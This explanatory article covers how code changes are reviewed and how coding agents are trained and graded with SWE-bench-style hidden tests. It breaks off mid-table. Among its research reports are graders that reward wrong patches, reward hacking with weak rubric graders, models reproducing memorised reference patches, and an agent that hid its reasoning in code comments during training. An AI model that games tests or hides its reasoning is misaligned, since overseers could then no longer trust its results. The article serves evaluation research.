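# Defining and Grading Good Code Changes to Train Coding Agents

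## How code changes are reviewed and how coding agents are trained

A coding agent is an AI model that completes programming tasks by reading files, running commands and editing code over many steps. Companies train these agents largely by having them attempt a task several times, grading each attempt, and adjusting the model to make the better-graded behavior more common. Most attempts end in a code change, or patch, which is a set of edits to an existing program's files.

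Software teams have established ways of judging code changes, which rely on people who know the program to read the change. Training a coding agent requires thousands of similar judgments, each expressed as a number and usually made without a person reading the change.

### From issue to merge

Programmers keep the files of any sizable program (its codebase) in a repository, which also stores the history of edits to them. Each saved point in that history is a commit, and a programmer can restore the files to any commit. Work often starts from an issue, which is a written bug report or feature request.

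Take an invented case. A small statistics library contains a function, `average`, and a user opens an issue: "`average` crashes on an empty list. It should handle this." The cause is simple. The function divides the sum of the numbers by how many there are, and with an empty list that means dividing by zero. A volunteer writes this patch:

```
 def average(numbers):
+    if not numbers:
+        return None
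     return sum(numbers) / len(numbers)
```

The lines with a plus sign are new (a minus sign would mark a deletion). If the list is empty, the function now returns `None`, which means "no value" in Python.

The volunteer also adds a unit test, which is a few lines of code that run one small piece of the program on a known input and compare the result with the answer the test's author expects. An existing test might check that the average of 2 and 4 is 3. The new test checks that the average of an empty list is `None`. It fails on the old code, because the function crashes, and passes once the patch is in. Large projects accumulate thousands of such tests, and much of their value is in showing when a repair to one function has broken another.

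The volunteer then opens a pull request, which submits the patch with a description for others to review and merge. A server immediately runs automated checks. It installs the project with the patch applied, runs the tests, and often runs other tools that look for formatting faults and common mistakes. Code review comes next. A maintainer, a person responsible for the codebase who decides which changes enter it, reads the patch and may well object to something that passed every check. For example, the maintainer might ask whether the function should return `None`, return 0, or stop with a clear error message, and whether other code that uses `average` can handle `None`. The new test can't show what the function should return, because the volunteer wrote it to match the patch. After some discussion, the maintainer either rejects the pull request or merges it, making the change part of the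 codebase.

### The SWE-bench task format

A merged pull request can provide a problem, a solution and a way to test the solution. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) used all three to build *SWE-bench*, a benchmark for language models. They collected pull requests from twelve popular Python projects and kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and edited the project's test files. For each, they reset the repository to its base commit, the version of the code just before the pull request's changes. The task text is the issue plus any comments posted before work on the fix began, since later comments might give the answer away. The pull request's edits to test files became the grader, and its remaining edits became the reference patch, the human solution that the project merged.

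Jimenez and colleagues sorted the tests by running them once without the reference patch and once with it. Tests that switch from failing to passing are called fail-to-pass tests, and check whether a change does what the issue asks. Tests that pass both times are called pass-to-pass tests, and check that the change doesn't break what already worked. In the invented case, the empty-list test is fail-to-pass and the test on 2 and 4 is pass-to-pass. The median SWE-bench task has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests.

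Of 93,139 candidate pull requests, 11,407 met the conditions before any code was run, and 2,294 were left once the code had to install and the tests had to run. Some tasks were discarded because their tests call a function that the reference patch introduced, and nobody could guess its name from the issue.

The model receives the issue and the codebase but not the tests. When it submits a patch, a script restores the base commit, adds the tests, applies the patch and runs the tests. The task counts as resolved only if every fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass test passes, and a test missing from the results counts as a failure. The reference patches edit 33 lines on average, in codebases that average 438,000 lines, so finding the right place to edit is a large part of the job.

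In 2023 the best model that Jimenez and colleagues tried, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the tasks. Scores have since risen so much that the original benchmark is much less useful. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), from the company behind the Cursor code editor, cites a score of 74.9% for OpenAI's GPT-5 on SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page describes how 93 software developers vetted that subset, three to a task, but now labels the benchmark "flawed". *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026), a survey, lists successors that cover other programming languages, visual bugs, whole new features and longer tasks.

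It is now used to train models as well as test them. SWE-Gym is a collection of 2,438 such tasks for training. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes SWE-Gym's hidden tests as the reward labels, since they alone determine what counts as success. Surge AI, a company that sells training data, had experts write 1,000 new repository tasks in the same format. Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) used these alongside 700 command-line tasks in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026), a review of more than 50 papers, recommends using test results as the main reward for issue resolution whenever tests exist, but notes that security, readability and efficiency are hard to reduce to one number.

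The format keeps the automated checks that a pull request ordinarily goes through but drops the maintainer's review. If the merged fix returned `None`, a patch that returns 0 fails and a clumsy patch that returns `None` passes, and nobody asks whether returning `None` was a good idea.

### How grades change the model

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token and samples one. Two attempts at the same task therefore usually proceed differently, and reinforcement learning makes use of those differences.

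The training system has the agent attempt each task several times. Each attempt, called a rollout, starts from a fresh copy of the repository and ends with a finished patch, and it can take more than a hundred steps. Zhang and colleagues and Mehta and colleagues sample 8 rollouts per task. *Groupwise Agentic Grading and Advantage Redistribution for Code Agent RL* (Dong, Zhao and colleagues at Xiaomi, 2026) uses 16. A grader gives each rollout a numerical reward. With SWE-bench-style tests, the reward is usually 1 if every test passes and 0 if any test fails.

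The system then subtracts the group's average reward from each rollout's reward. The result is the rollout's advantage:

advantage = reward − average reward of all rollouts for the same task

Suppose the agent makes four attempts at the `average` task, and the hidden test expects `None`.

| Rollout | What the patch does | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Returns `None` for an empty list | 1 | +0.5 |
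| B | Returns `None`, and needlessly rewrites half the file | 1 | +0.5 |
| C | Returns 0 for an empty list | 0 | −0.5 |
| D | Still crashes | 0 | −0.5 |

The rewards are 1, 1, 0, 0 and their average is 0.5. An algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its probabilities, so that tokens the agent wrote in A and B become slightly more likely in similar situations and tokens from C and D slightly less likely. The calculation leaves out text that came back from tools, such as test logs, because the model didn't write it. A single advantage applies to the whole rollout, so if A spent twenty steps on a dead end before finding the fix, the update reinforces the dead end too. Over many tasks this effect should mostly cancel out, provided that dead ends turn up at least as often in failed rollouts.

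The updated model then attempts the next batch of tasks. One training run by Zhang and colleagues goes through 80 rounds of 16 tasks with 8 rollouts each, or 10,240 rollouts. At ten minutes per patch, a reviewer would need about 1,700 hours for this one run on a fairly small model, so code review in its usual form can't keep up with training.

The algorithm subtracts the average because a reward of 1 means little by itself, since every attempt at an easy task might earn it. The average measures how well the agent already does on the task, so only departures from it are informative. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced this version of the idea as Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). Earlier practice trained a second model, typically about as large as the first, to supply the baseline, while calculating the group average takes almost no extra computation.

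GRPO in its original form also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, a measure of how spread out they are. This turns the ±0.5 above into ±1. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) showed in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that the division gives extra weight to tasks that the model nearly always or nearly never solves, and they dropped it. Cursor also dropped it for its commercial agent, because it magnifies tiny differences between rollouts with nearly equal rewards. Suppose four rollouts all solve the task, and a small style penalty leaves their rewards at 1, 1, 1 and 0.99. Subtracting the mean gives the last one an advantage of −0.0075. Dividing by the standard deviation makes it −1.73, which penalizes the rollout more than a failed one in the table above would be after the same division.

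If all the rewards in a group are equal, which happens often, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. Mehta and colleagues calculate that when each attempt has a 10% chance of passing, 43% of groups of eight attempts have equal rewards. At a 5% chance, 66% do. In the runs that Zhang and colleagues traced on the original SWE-Gym tasks, only 2,365 of 3,840 groups had any difference in reward. In the Baidu paper *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (2026), Zhu, Zhang and colleagues calculate that a pass-or-fail reward gives its strongest signal when about half the attempts pass.

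### The model learns whatever separates the grades

The algorithm uses only rollouts and their scores, with no definition of good code. It makes the model more likely to do whatever distinguishes the high-scoring rollouts from the low-scoring ones, whether or not anyone intended that difference to count.

The four attempts in the table show two ways this can go wrong. First, rollout C is a fair reading of an issue that said only "handle this", yet training discourages it as strongly as D, which fixed nothing. C failed where A and B passed because it guessed differently about `None`. Zhang and colleagues describe this effect in real tasks, where tests that reject some reasonable patches lead training to favor patches that happen to match details the issue never stated. The second problem, which Dong and colleagues start from, is that rollout B gets exactly as much credit as A. Passing attempts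 in a group all receive the same advantage, so the tests alone don't train the model to prefer a small, clean fix to a sprawling one.

Random grading errors do less harm than one might fear, because they don't push training in a consistent direction. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of faulty graders, mostly in mathematics and code, and concludes that the kind of error matters more than its frequency. In one study, researchers flipped the rewards on 40% of math questions, and a small model still reached 72% on a standard test, compared with about 76% with correct rewards. A different model collapsed at 30%, so this tolerance isn't reliable. In another study, researchers made the grader accept wrong answers to arithmetic problems if they contained the word "python". The model's true success rate ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% after training with a sound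 grader. An error like this, which depends on something the model can do, pushes training in the same direction every time.

Such surprises also occur in commercial training. While Cursor was training its agent, the model began to leave long passages of its reasoning in code comments, and it sometimes abandoned its other tools and did everything through the terminal. Cursor monitors for habits like these during training and adds rewards to counter them when needed.

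### Comparing models and training them

The same tests can rank finished models or train a new one, but a grader that is good enough for ranking may not be good enough for training. If a benchmark's tests wrongly reject one correct patch in ten, every model's score will be too low, but the ranking will still be right as long as the errors affect all models equally. In training, the grades change the model, so when the grader accepts a bad patch, the model produces more patches like it in the next round. Repeated training therefore steers the model toward the cases the grader handles worst.

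Benchmarks are also under pressure, because developers want high scores and public tasks leak into training data. According to Cursor, OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified results after finding that leading models could produce reference patches from memory. Epoch AI cuts off network access during its tests and deletes the part of the repository's history that contains the human fix, so that a model can't look it up. An evaluator can make such corrections between tests, but during a training run the agent keeps adapting to the grader round after round.

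A grader's accuracy on a fixed set of patches is therefore a weaker guide to its accuracy during training than it seems. Gupta and Joshi note that nearly all published error rates come from fixed sets of outputs, while training keeps changing the outputs being graded. In one study they cite, a grader working without reference answers caught 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but 17% from a strong one. They suspect that audits on fixed outputs understate how many exploitable errors a model will find during training, but nobody has measured this directly. *No Free Checker* (Yu and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that a grader of robot behavior can agree with people on ordinary attempts but fail on the kinds of attempts that training pushes the robot toward.

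The clearest measurement of the gap comes from medical and scientific question answering. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares training runs graded by a weak model (GPT-4o-mini) with runs graded by a stronger one. A separate panel of graders, not used for training, also scored the answers. With the weak grader, the training reward rose sharply, but the panel's scores rose much less and soon leveled off. On an independent medical benchmark, the model trained with the weak grader peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The model trained with the stronger grader was still improving when its run ended.

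## What makes a code change good

Judging whether a grader is accurate requires some idea of what a good change is. Maintainers look for several qualities, and a change can have some of them but not others. A single small bug is enough to show how these qualities differ.

### One bug and four patches

A library's `parse_date` function turns text such as "2023-02-14" into a date. A user opens an issue: "`parse_date` accepts 30 February. I tried 2023-02-30 and 2024-02-30, and both should give an error." The bug occurs because the function never compares the day with the length of the month. Contributors submit four patches.

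Patch A adds two lines, using a helper function that the library already has:

```
 def parse_date(text):
     year, month, day = read_numbers(text)
+    if day > days_in_month(year, month):
+        raise InvalidDate(text)
     return Date(year, month, day)
```

It also adds a test to check that 30 February 2025 and 31 April 2023 produce an error and that 29 February 2024, a real date, still works.

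Patch B contains the same fix and the same test. It also reformats three unrelated files, changing line breaks and quotation marks.

Patch C raises an error if the text matches either of the two strings in the issue. Its test uses those two strings.

Patch D fixes the fault as Patch A does and has an equivalent test, but its error is called `DateOutOfRange` instead of `InvalidDate`. The issue doesn't name an error, and the library already uses both names for bad input.

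### Eight qualities

A change *solves the stated problem* if the behavior described in the issue is gone. Patch C fails here because it still accepts 30 February 2025. A change *serves the requester's intent* if it also achieves what the requester evidently wanted the fix for. A patch that rejects 30 February in every year but still accepts 31 April solves the stated problem, but it doesn't serve the intent of a requester who wants impossible dates rejected.

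A change *breaks nothing else* if it preserves all other behavior that people rightly rely on. Programs that pass 30 February to `parse_date` will now stop with an error, but that isn't breakage because the issue requested it. It would be breakage if `parse_date` also rejected 29 February in a leap year.

A change *carries tests that would catch the fault* if those tests fail whenever the fault is present. Patch C's test fails on the old code but passes on the new code, even though the fault is still there. A correct fix can also come with a useless test, so reviewers have to judge the fix and the test separately. Google's *What to look for in a code review* points out that a person has to check tests because programmers rarely write tests for them.

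A change *touches only what it must* if removing any part of it would leave the job unfinished. Because Patch B also reformats code, the reviewer has to read three extra files to make sure that nothing else changed, and anyone who later wants to undo the fix has to separate it from the formatting. This is true even if the reformatting improves every line it touches. Google asks authors to send such reformatting as a separate change.

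A change *follows local conventions and is readable* if it looks like the code around it and another contributor can understand it quickly. It *leaves later changes easy* if it doesn't add work for whoever edits the code next. A readable patch can still make later changes harder. For example, a patch that wrote out the length of each month inside `parse_date` instead of using the existing helper would be easy to follow, but contributors would then have to keep two copies of the calendar rules consistent.

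Finally, a change is *worth making at all* if it leaves the codebase better off, regardless of how well it's written. Of 600 rejected agent pull requests in *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026), 142 duplicated work in another pull request, and 24 more added features or changes the maintainers didn't want. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) describes a pull request that was technically correct but sped up the wrong part of the program, so the maintainers closed it.

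| Quality | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solves the stated problem | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Serves the requester's intent | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Breaks nothing else | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Carries tests that would catch the fault | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Touches only what it must | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Follows conventions and is readable | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Leaves later changes easy | Yes | Mostly | No | Yes |
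| Is worth making at all | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

Patch B gets "mostly" because its reformatting can conflict with other people's edits to the same files. Patch C is small and breaks nothing, but it's arguably worse than no patch, since merging it would close the issue without fixing the fault. Patch D is as good as Patch A, and only a test that requires the name `InvalidDate` would separate them. If the library had always used `InvalidDate` for bad dates, though, Patch D would break a convention, and existing programs that check for `InvalidDate` would miss the new error.

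### "A competent maintainer would merge it"

The eight verdicts still have to be combined into one decision. A popular shortcut is to define a good change as one that a competent maintainer would merge. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) describes a benchmark built around this definition for Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin. The definition depends on four premises: that maintainers know the relevant standard, that they agree with each other, that what they can see at review time is what matters, and that their merge decisions reflect quality.

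Maintainers know part of the standard because they set it. If the date library's maintainers prefer the name `InvalidDate`, or don't want support for the Julian calendar, no outside fact could prove them wrong. But they can be wrong about security, and can sincerely approve a change that leaks passwords. The code review chapter of Google's book on software engineering describes three separate approvals. Another engineer confirms that the code is correct and understandable, an owner of that part of the codebase confirms that it belongs there, and someone with a qualification in the programming language confirms that it follows good practice. One person often gives all three, but Google also tells reviewers to bring in someone qualified when a change involves areas such as privacy or security. "Competent" therefore has to mean competent in everything the change affects, which may take more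 than one person.

The premise that maintainers agree is harder to defend. Competent maintainers can reach different verdicts on the same patch (how often they do has to be measured), and the definition then makes that patch both good and bad. Tying the definition to a particular codebase helps, because maintainers of projects with different conventions no longer contradict each other. Google removes some of the remaining disputes by telling reviewers to accept the author's choice if the author can show that several designs are equally valid. This rule settles disputes over taste, but maintainers of one project can still disagree about, for example, whether a risky fix should wait for the next release. Whoever builds a grader then has to choose between asking one maintainer, taking a majority vote, and counting only the objections that all the maintainers share.

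Some of what matters about a change becomes visible only after review. In *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, Xia and Miller (2026) tracked code that 182 open-source projects merged between May 2025 and May 2026. They recorded whether a later commit changed or removed each line, and why. Agent-written and human-written lines needed maintenance at similar rates overall, but agent code needed corrective work, such as bug fixes, at a 46% higher rate and introduced more security weaknesses.

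However, many changes enter a codebase without review, so problems in them aren't evidence that reviewers miss things. Xia and Miller found that for each increase of ten percentage points in a project's share of unreviewed merges, the maintenance burden for agent code was roughly 6% higher. Reviewers probably catch some problems that would cause trouble later, although projects that skip reviews may also be careless in other ways.

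The premise that merging tracks quality is the easiest to check against records, and the records give it little support. *Does Code Quality Affect Pull Request Acceptance?* (Lenarduzzi, Nikkola and colleagues, 2019) examined 36,986 pull requests in 28 Java projects. It used a static analysis tool, which scans code for known bad patterns without running it, and found that the tool's warnings had no effect on whether maintainers accepted a pull request. But the tool is a poor measure of quality, because some of its rules concern only coding style and it can't tell whether a change solves the right problem. In an earlier survey that the paper cites, developers put code quality among their main reasons for accepting a change, so they may mean something by "quality" that the tool doesn't measure.

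Rejections are also hard to interpret. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) sorted 353 rejected agent pull requests by cause and found visible technical failures in only 126. Another 110 had other causes, and 117 had no clear cause. *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues, 2026) reports that some maintainers reject a change because an AI wrote it and no person has checked it closely enough. Merged changes have faults too. In *Beyond Bug Fixes*, Cynthia, Muttakin and Roy (2026) ran another analysis tool on 1,210 merged bug fixes by agents and found new problems in 190 of them, including function calls with the wrong number of arguments, which can crash a program. The study had no human-written fixes for comparison, so it doesn't show whether agents introduce such problems more often than people do.

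One fair defense of the definition is that it concerns what a competent maintainer *would* merge after a proper look, while the records show what busy people did merge. A patch that duplicates someone else's, for example, may be mergeable in itself. But each idealization (more time, more expertise, no prejudice about who wrote the code, knowledge of later bugs) makes the imagined maintainer less like anyone a developer could actually ask. At the limit, a competent maintainer is just someone who merges all and only the good changes, which makes the definition circular. The definition works better as a measuring procedure in which real maintainers of the codebase get enough time to review the patch and are asked whether they would merge it. Their answer is strong evidence about most of the eight qualities and weaker evidence about hidden faults and problems that appear later.

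### Google's code health standard

Google's *The Standard of Code Review* says reviewers should approve a change once it "definitely improves the overall code health of the system", even if it isn't perfect. Google gives no formula for code health, but mentions maintainability, readability and ease of understanding. Other projects have adopted the idea. *The purpose of code review*, a guide for the tidyverse, a family of packages in the R programming language, repeats much of the wording.

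Under this standard, the reviewer compares the patched codebase with the current one, not with an ideal one. If Patch A had a slightly clumsy variable name, the reviewer could approve the patch and mention the name in a comment marked "Nit", which the author can ignore. A change that makes the codebase worse shouldn't go in, except in an emergency.

Code health can't be the whole standard. If Patch B's reformatting brings three untidy files into line with the style guide, Patch B improves the codebase more than Patch A does, so Google needs its separate rule about reformatting to explain what is wrong with Patch B. Google also lets a reviewer reject a well-designed feature just because the system shouldn't have it, so whether a change is worth making is a separate question too.

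Under mergeability, a person decides whether to accept a change and the reasons are left open, while code health gives reviewers a reason they can argue about. According to Google's book chapter, the company values review more for ensuring that changes will still be understandable as the codebase grows than for checking correctness. SWE-bench-style grading doesn't measure that understandability at all.

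Both approaches produce a yes or a no. That is enough for deciding what to merge, but often not for training, because the model learns nothing from a set of patches that all get the same reward. A trainer who wants the cleanest of eight acceptable patches to get the highest reward has to score details that Google's reviewers mark as optional.

### When the qualities conflict

Suppose the programmer writing Patch A notices that a neighboring function, `parse_time`, accepts 25:00. Whether they fix it depends on whether they value thoroughness or restraint more. Google's *Small CLs* (a CL, or changelist, is a code change) recommends making one self-contained change at a time. It allows small cleanups, such as renaming a local variable, but puts larger restructuring in a separate change. Kent Beck's *Structure & Behavior PRs* is stricter, recommending that a pull request change either the code's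 structure or its behavior, but not both.

Size matters partly because the reviewer has to understand everything in the change. Google considers 100 lines usually reasonable and 1,000 usually too many, and lets reviewers reject a change for its size alone. In Nakashima and colleagues' sample, every pull request that maintainers rejected for being too large came from an agent. For the date parser, an agent can be both thorough and restrained if it covers 31 April, which has the same cause as the reported fault, and reports the `parse_time` bug without fixing it in this patch.

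A conflict between local convention and better design is harder to settle. Suppose every other function in the library returns `None` for bad input. Callers easily forget to check for it, so raising an error would be safer. Google treats its written style guide as final on style but wants reviewers to judge design on engineering principles. Where no other rule applies, reviewers may ask for consistency with the existing code if that doesn't make the codebase worse. Most maintainers would probably want `None` in this patch, because users are likely to misuse a single function that behaves differently, and would consider changing all the functions together as a separate proposal. That's sensible for one patch, but a grader that always rewards convention will also train the agent never to improve a bad convention.

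What the user literally asks for can also differ from what they evidently need. Requests to coding agents are often brief. In a benchmark that Cursor built from its own engineers' sessions, the median task description is 390 characters, compared with 1,185 to 3,055 in public benchmarks. In one of these tasks, an engineer complained that a job reported failure even though its second and third attempts had succeeded, and asked the agent to check a section of code for a bug. The cause was a build tool, which translates the code before it runs. It had mistranslated one line, so an old error carried over into later attempts. An agent that checked only the code as written would have found no mistake.

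An agent can also read too much into a request. A workable rule is for the agent to decide only what the request leaves open. If the issue had asked for `None`, an agent that raised an error because it considered errors safer would be overruling a decision that wasn't its own. Mergeability is a limited test of this when the requester and the maintainer are different people, because a maintainer may merge a change that doesn't meet the requester's need.

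### Damage that builds up over many changes

Google warns its reviewers that codebases often deteriorate through many small losses in quality. Each loss may be too slight to justify rejecting a patch. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy et al., 2026) is designed to measure this deterioration, using 36 problems divided into 196 stages. The agent first writes a program from scratch. At each later stage, it gets a new specification and must extend its own code without access to the conversation in which it wrote that code. The specifications describe only the program's external behavior, so the agent decides how to organize the code.

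One problem calls for a code search tool that at first needs to search only Python files. The next stage adds JavaScript and C++, and the last adds three more languages. If the agent scattered Python-specific logic through the first version, it has to rewrite much of the program to support them. In SWE-bench, by contrast, the agent starts each task from code that people organized, so it never has to build on its own earlier code.

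Orlanski and colleagues calculate two measures of quality separately from the test results. One is verbosity, the share of lines that either duplicate other code or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code. The other is erosion, which rises when an agent keeps adding logic to functions that are already complicated. It builds on cyclomatic complexity, a count of the independent paths through a function, which grows with every `if` and every loop. Each function gets a mass:

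mass = cyclomatic complexity × √(lines of code)

erosion = mass of functions with complexity above 10 ÷ mass of all functions

Suppose a program has one function of 100 lines with a complexity of 16, and four functions of 25 lines, each with a complexity of 4. The large function has a mass of 16 × 10 = 160, and each small one has a mass of 4 × 5 = 20. Erosion is 160 ÷ 240, or about 0.67.

Across 15 models, erosion rose during 77% of attempts and verbosity during 75.5%. In one attempt, Claude Opus 4.7 began with a 38-line main function that used a standard tool to read the user's options. By the eighth and last stage, the function had grown to 240 lines and its complexity had risen from 13 to 92. The agent had replaced the standard tool with hand-written code that handled seven options in seven nearly identical blocks.

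The agents' code had an average erosion of 0.68 and an average verbosity of 0.44, compared with 0.34 and 0.19 in 473 human-written Python repositories. This comparison is only suggestive, because the repositories are maintained projects and the agents' programs were new. Instructions to avoid bad habits reduced GPT-5.5's average erosion from 0.49 to 0.21, but the share of stages at which it passed every test also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%. Even with the instructions, the code got worse from stage to stage in most cases.

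Newer models have improved more on verbosity than on structure. Snorkel AI, which helped fund *SlopCode Bench*, publishes a leaderboard for the benchmark. In November 2026, GPT-6 Astra had the best score, passing every test at 16.3% of stages. Its verbosity of 0.16 was below the human average, but its erosion was 0.56.

It's less clear how much this erosion matters for later work. The cost of a stage more than doubled between the start and the end of a problem, but the programs also grew and had more requirements to meet. Orlanski and colleagues found almost no correlation between erosion and the share of tests passed at the next stage (−0.02), and a weak one with the next stage's cost (0.17). The number of lines in the program predicted cost much better (0.50). A high erosion score is therefore weak evidence that the next change will be harder. A more direct test would be to give agents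 the same follow-up task starting from different patches, and compare their success rates and costs.

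## What passing tests shows about a change

Most training runs rely on tests, which check only some of the qualities that make a change good. A pass tells us less when bad patches often pass or good ones often fail, and both happen more often than tests' reputation for objectivity suggests.

### Why tests became the standard reward

Grading another patch with tests takes some computer time but no reviewer, and for tasks built from merged pull requests, the project's contributors have already written the tests. Anyone can rerun a failed test and see the same wrong output, which leaves little to dispute. Masud and colleagues add that test results don't depend on any model, whereas a learned grader's scores can drift as its underlying model changes. According to *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by the team behind Alibaba's Qwen models, expert reviewers capture more of what the user wanted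 but can't handle the volume, while model judges can but are easier to fool.

Tests can give different results on identical code. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) describes a filter for tasks with such tests, which removed 6.8% of the candidate tasks from SWE-Gym and 9.4% from SWE-rebench, another training collection. Most of the tasks rejected from SWE-Gym had tests that depended on incidental details such as the time zone or the order in which Python lists the members of a set.

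### What a pass establishes

Passing tests shows that the patched program behaves as the test writers expected on the inputs they chose. It doesn't show how the program behaves on other inputs. It also doesn't show whether the patch is readable, small or worth making, which is partly why maintainers reject some patches that pass.

Suppose the date library from the previous section had merged Patch A with a weaker test that checks only the two dates in the issue and expects the error `InvalidDate`. As a hidden test, it would accept Patch C, which recognizes only those two strings, so Patch C would be a false positive (a bad change that the grader accepts). It would also reject Patch D, which fixes the fault but names its error `DateOutOfRange`. Rejecting a good change like this is called a false negative.

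*SWE-ABS* (2026), which describes a method for strengthening benchmark tests, calls developer-written tests necessary but insufficient, meaning that a correct patch must pass them but a patch that passes may still be wrong. Patch D contradicts the first part of that claim because it is correct but fails the tests, and such cases are common.

### Wrong fixes that pass

Some hidden tests leave most of a change unchecked. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes a task to add a cache, a store of recent results, to a program called flipt. The tests cover only what happens when something goes wrong, so a patch passes even if its function for reading the cache always returns "false" and its function for writing to the cache does nothing.

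Subtler cases are harder to count, because someone has to show that a passing patch is wrong. Zhang and colleagues collected 1,854 different passing patches that a small model wrote for tasks from SWE-Gym. They counted a patch as a false positive only if two AI models judged it incorrect and a script gave the same output on the original code and the reference patch but a different output on the suspect patch. By this rule, 26.1% of the passing patches were wrong. The true share could be higher, because the rule finds only patches that break existing behavior and another 37.3% remained undetermined. It could also be lower, because when two of the researchers checked 15 of the false positives, one agreed with 10 and the other with 12.

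Estimates for SWE-bench Verified are similar. According to *SWE-Proof* (2026), new tests overturned 26.8% of the patches that had passed all the original tests. Each new test had to fail on the agent's patch and pass on the reference patch. This is a looser standard for calling a patch wrong, since a test for the name `InvalidDate` would meet it and overturn Patch D. The strengthened tests of *SWE-ABS* rejected 2,184 of 11,041 passing patches, or about 20%. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) notes that the researchers first had to revise or remove new tests in 53 of the 500 tasks because those tests were tied to details of the reference patch.

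### Right fixes that fail

Tests from a merged pull request are prone to false negatives because contributors usually write them when they already have a fix, to check that this fix works and will keep working. A test written for that purpose can reasonably call a new helper function by name or compare an error message word for word, but an agent that starts from the issue has never seen the name or the message. The issue is also older than the fix, so the tests may check for things that contributors settled in discussion or added along the way and that the task doesn't mention.

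To measure how common this is, Zhang and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol examine every assertion, or individual check, in SWE-Gym's fail-to-pass tests. Whenever either model suspected that an assertion could reject a correct patch, coding agents wrote an alternative fix that followed the issue but differed from the reference patch in the suspect detail. They then ran the tests on it. Requiring a detail that an agent could infer from the codebase, such as a naming convention, didn't count as an error.

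Of 2,001 tasks, 1,091 (55%) had a test that rejected a reasonable fix. In about half of these, a test checked behavior that the issue didn't request. Unstated function names and interfaces, exact strings, and arbitrary design choices were each a factor in about a fifth. The 55% may be somewhat high, because when two of the researchers reviewed 45 suspect assertions without seeing the verdicts, they agreed in 33 cases that the issue and the codebase left the detail open.

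Some disagreements are about what the requester wanted, so better tests can't settle them. In one task, the issue describes a conversion function's mishandling of arrays with no dimensions and gives the underlying cause. The hidden test also checks the function on the plain number 5. One AI model judged this an unfair extension of the issue, while the other judged that a fix that still mishandled plain numbers hadn't addressed the stated cause.

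### OpenAI's two audits

OpenAI has published two audits of widely used benchmarks. The first, *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026), covered the 138 of 500 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model didn't solve consistently over 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every problem they reported.

The reviewers found serious faults in the tests or the task description of 59.4% of the 138 tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required implementation details that weren't in the description. One task, for example, was to make a diagram tool read Python's type annotations. The hidden tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the reference patch happened to create, so any solution without a function of that name fails before any check runs. In another 18.8%, the tests checked functionality outside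 the description. One such task came from a pull request that fixed three separate faults in a mathematical function, and its tests cover all three although the description mentions only one. Another 5.1% had other faults.

The 59.4% applies only to tasks that o3 struggled with, which are the most likely to be faulty. The audit found 82 faulty tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark. OpenAI didn't audit the other 362 tasks, so 16.4% is a minimum, yet it is already well above the 5–10% that Epoch AI had once estimated. Because the audit started from failures, it also provides little evidence about false positives.

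A pass on a faulty task can be suspicious. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only` that the task description doesn't specify. The model's written reasoning referred to a later version of the software that had added such a parameter, so the model was evidently drawing on its memory of the project.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark with 731 public tasks, and also audited it. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, from July 2026, describes an automated filter that read the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. In one review of the flagged tasks, AI agents investigated each task several times and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In a separate review, five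 engineers examined each flagged task and formed their own opinions before seeing the automated analysis. They judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

This audit sorted the faults into four types: tests that are too strict, prompts that omit requirements, prompts that mislead, and tests that cover too little. The engineers and the agents differed most on tests that cover too little, which the engineers chose as the main problem for 9.4% of the benchmark and the agents for 4.1%. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so the 30% figure may be too low.

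Dan and colleagues, at Scale AI and Reflection AI, then repaired the benchmark. They fixed or removed 480 of the 731 tasks, but that figure isn't comparable with OpenAI's, because in 247 of those tasks the main defect was in the grading setup or environment. Some grading scripts ran so many unrelated tests that they ran out of memory. On the 642 tasks that remained, Claude Opus 5 scored 99.4%. Defects in the benchmark had clearly caused at least some earlier failures. In one task, an agent had to list a Mac application under a fallback name. The instructions led agents to report `Sample.app`, but the hidden test required `Sample`, and every system failed. After the researchers added an instruction to drop the ending, all five systems they retested solved the task.

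### From error rates to rewards

Suppose an agent attempts a task 100 times and 40 of its patches are good. Of the good patches, 90% pass the tests, and so do 20% of the bad ones.

| | Pass | Fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good patches | 36 | 4 | 40 |
| Bad patches | 12 | 48 | 60 |
| Total | 48 | 52 | 100 |

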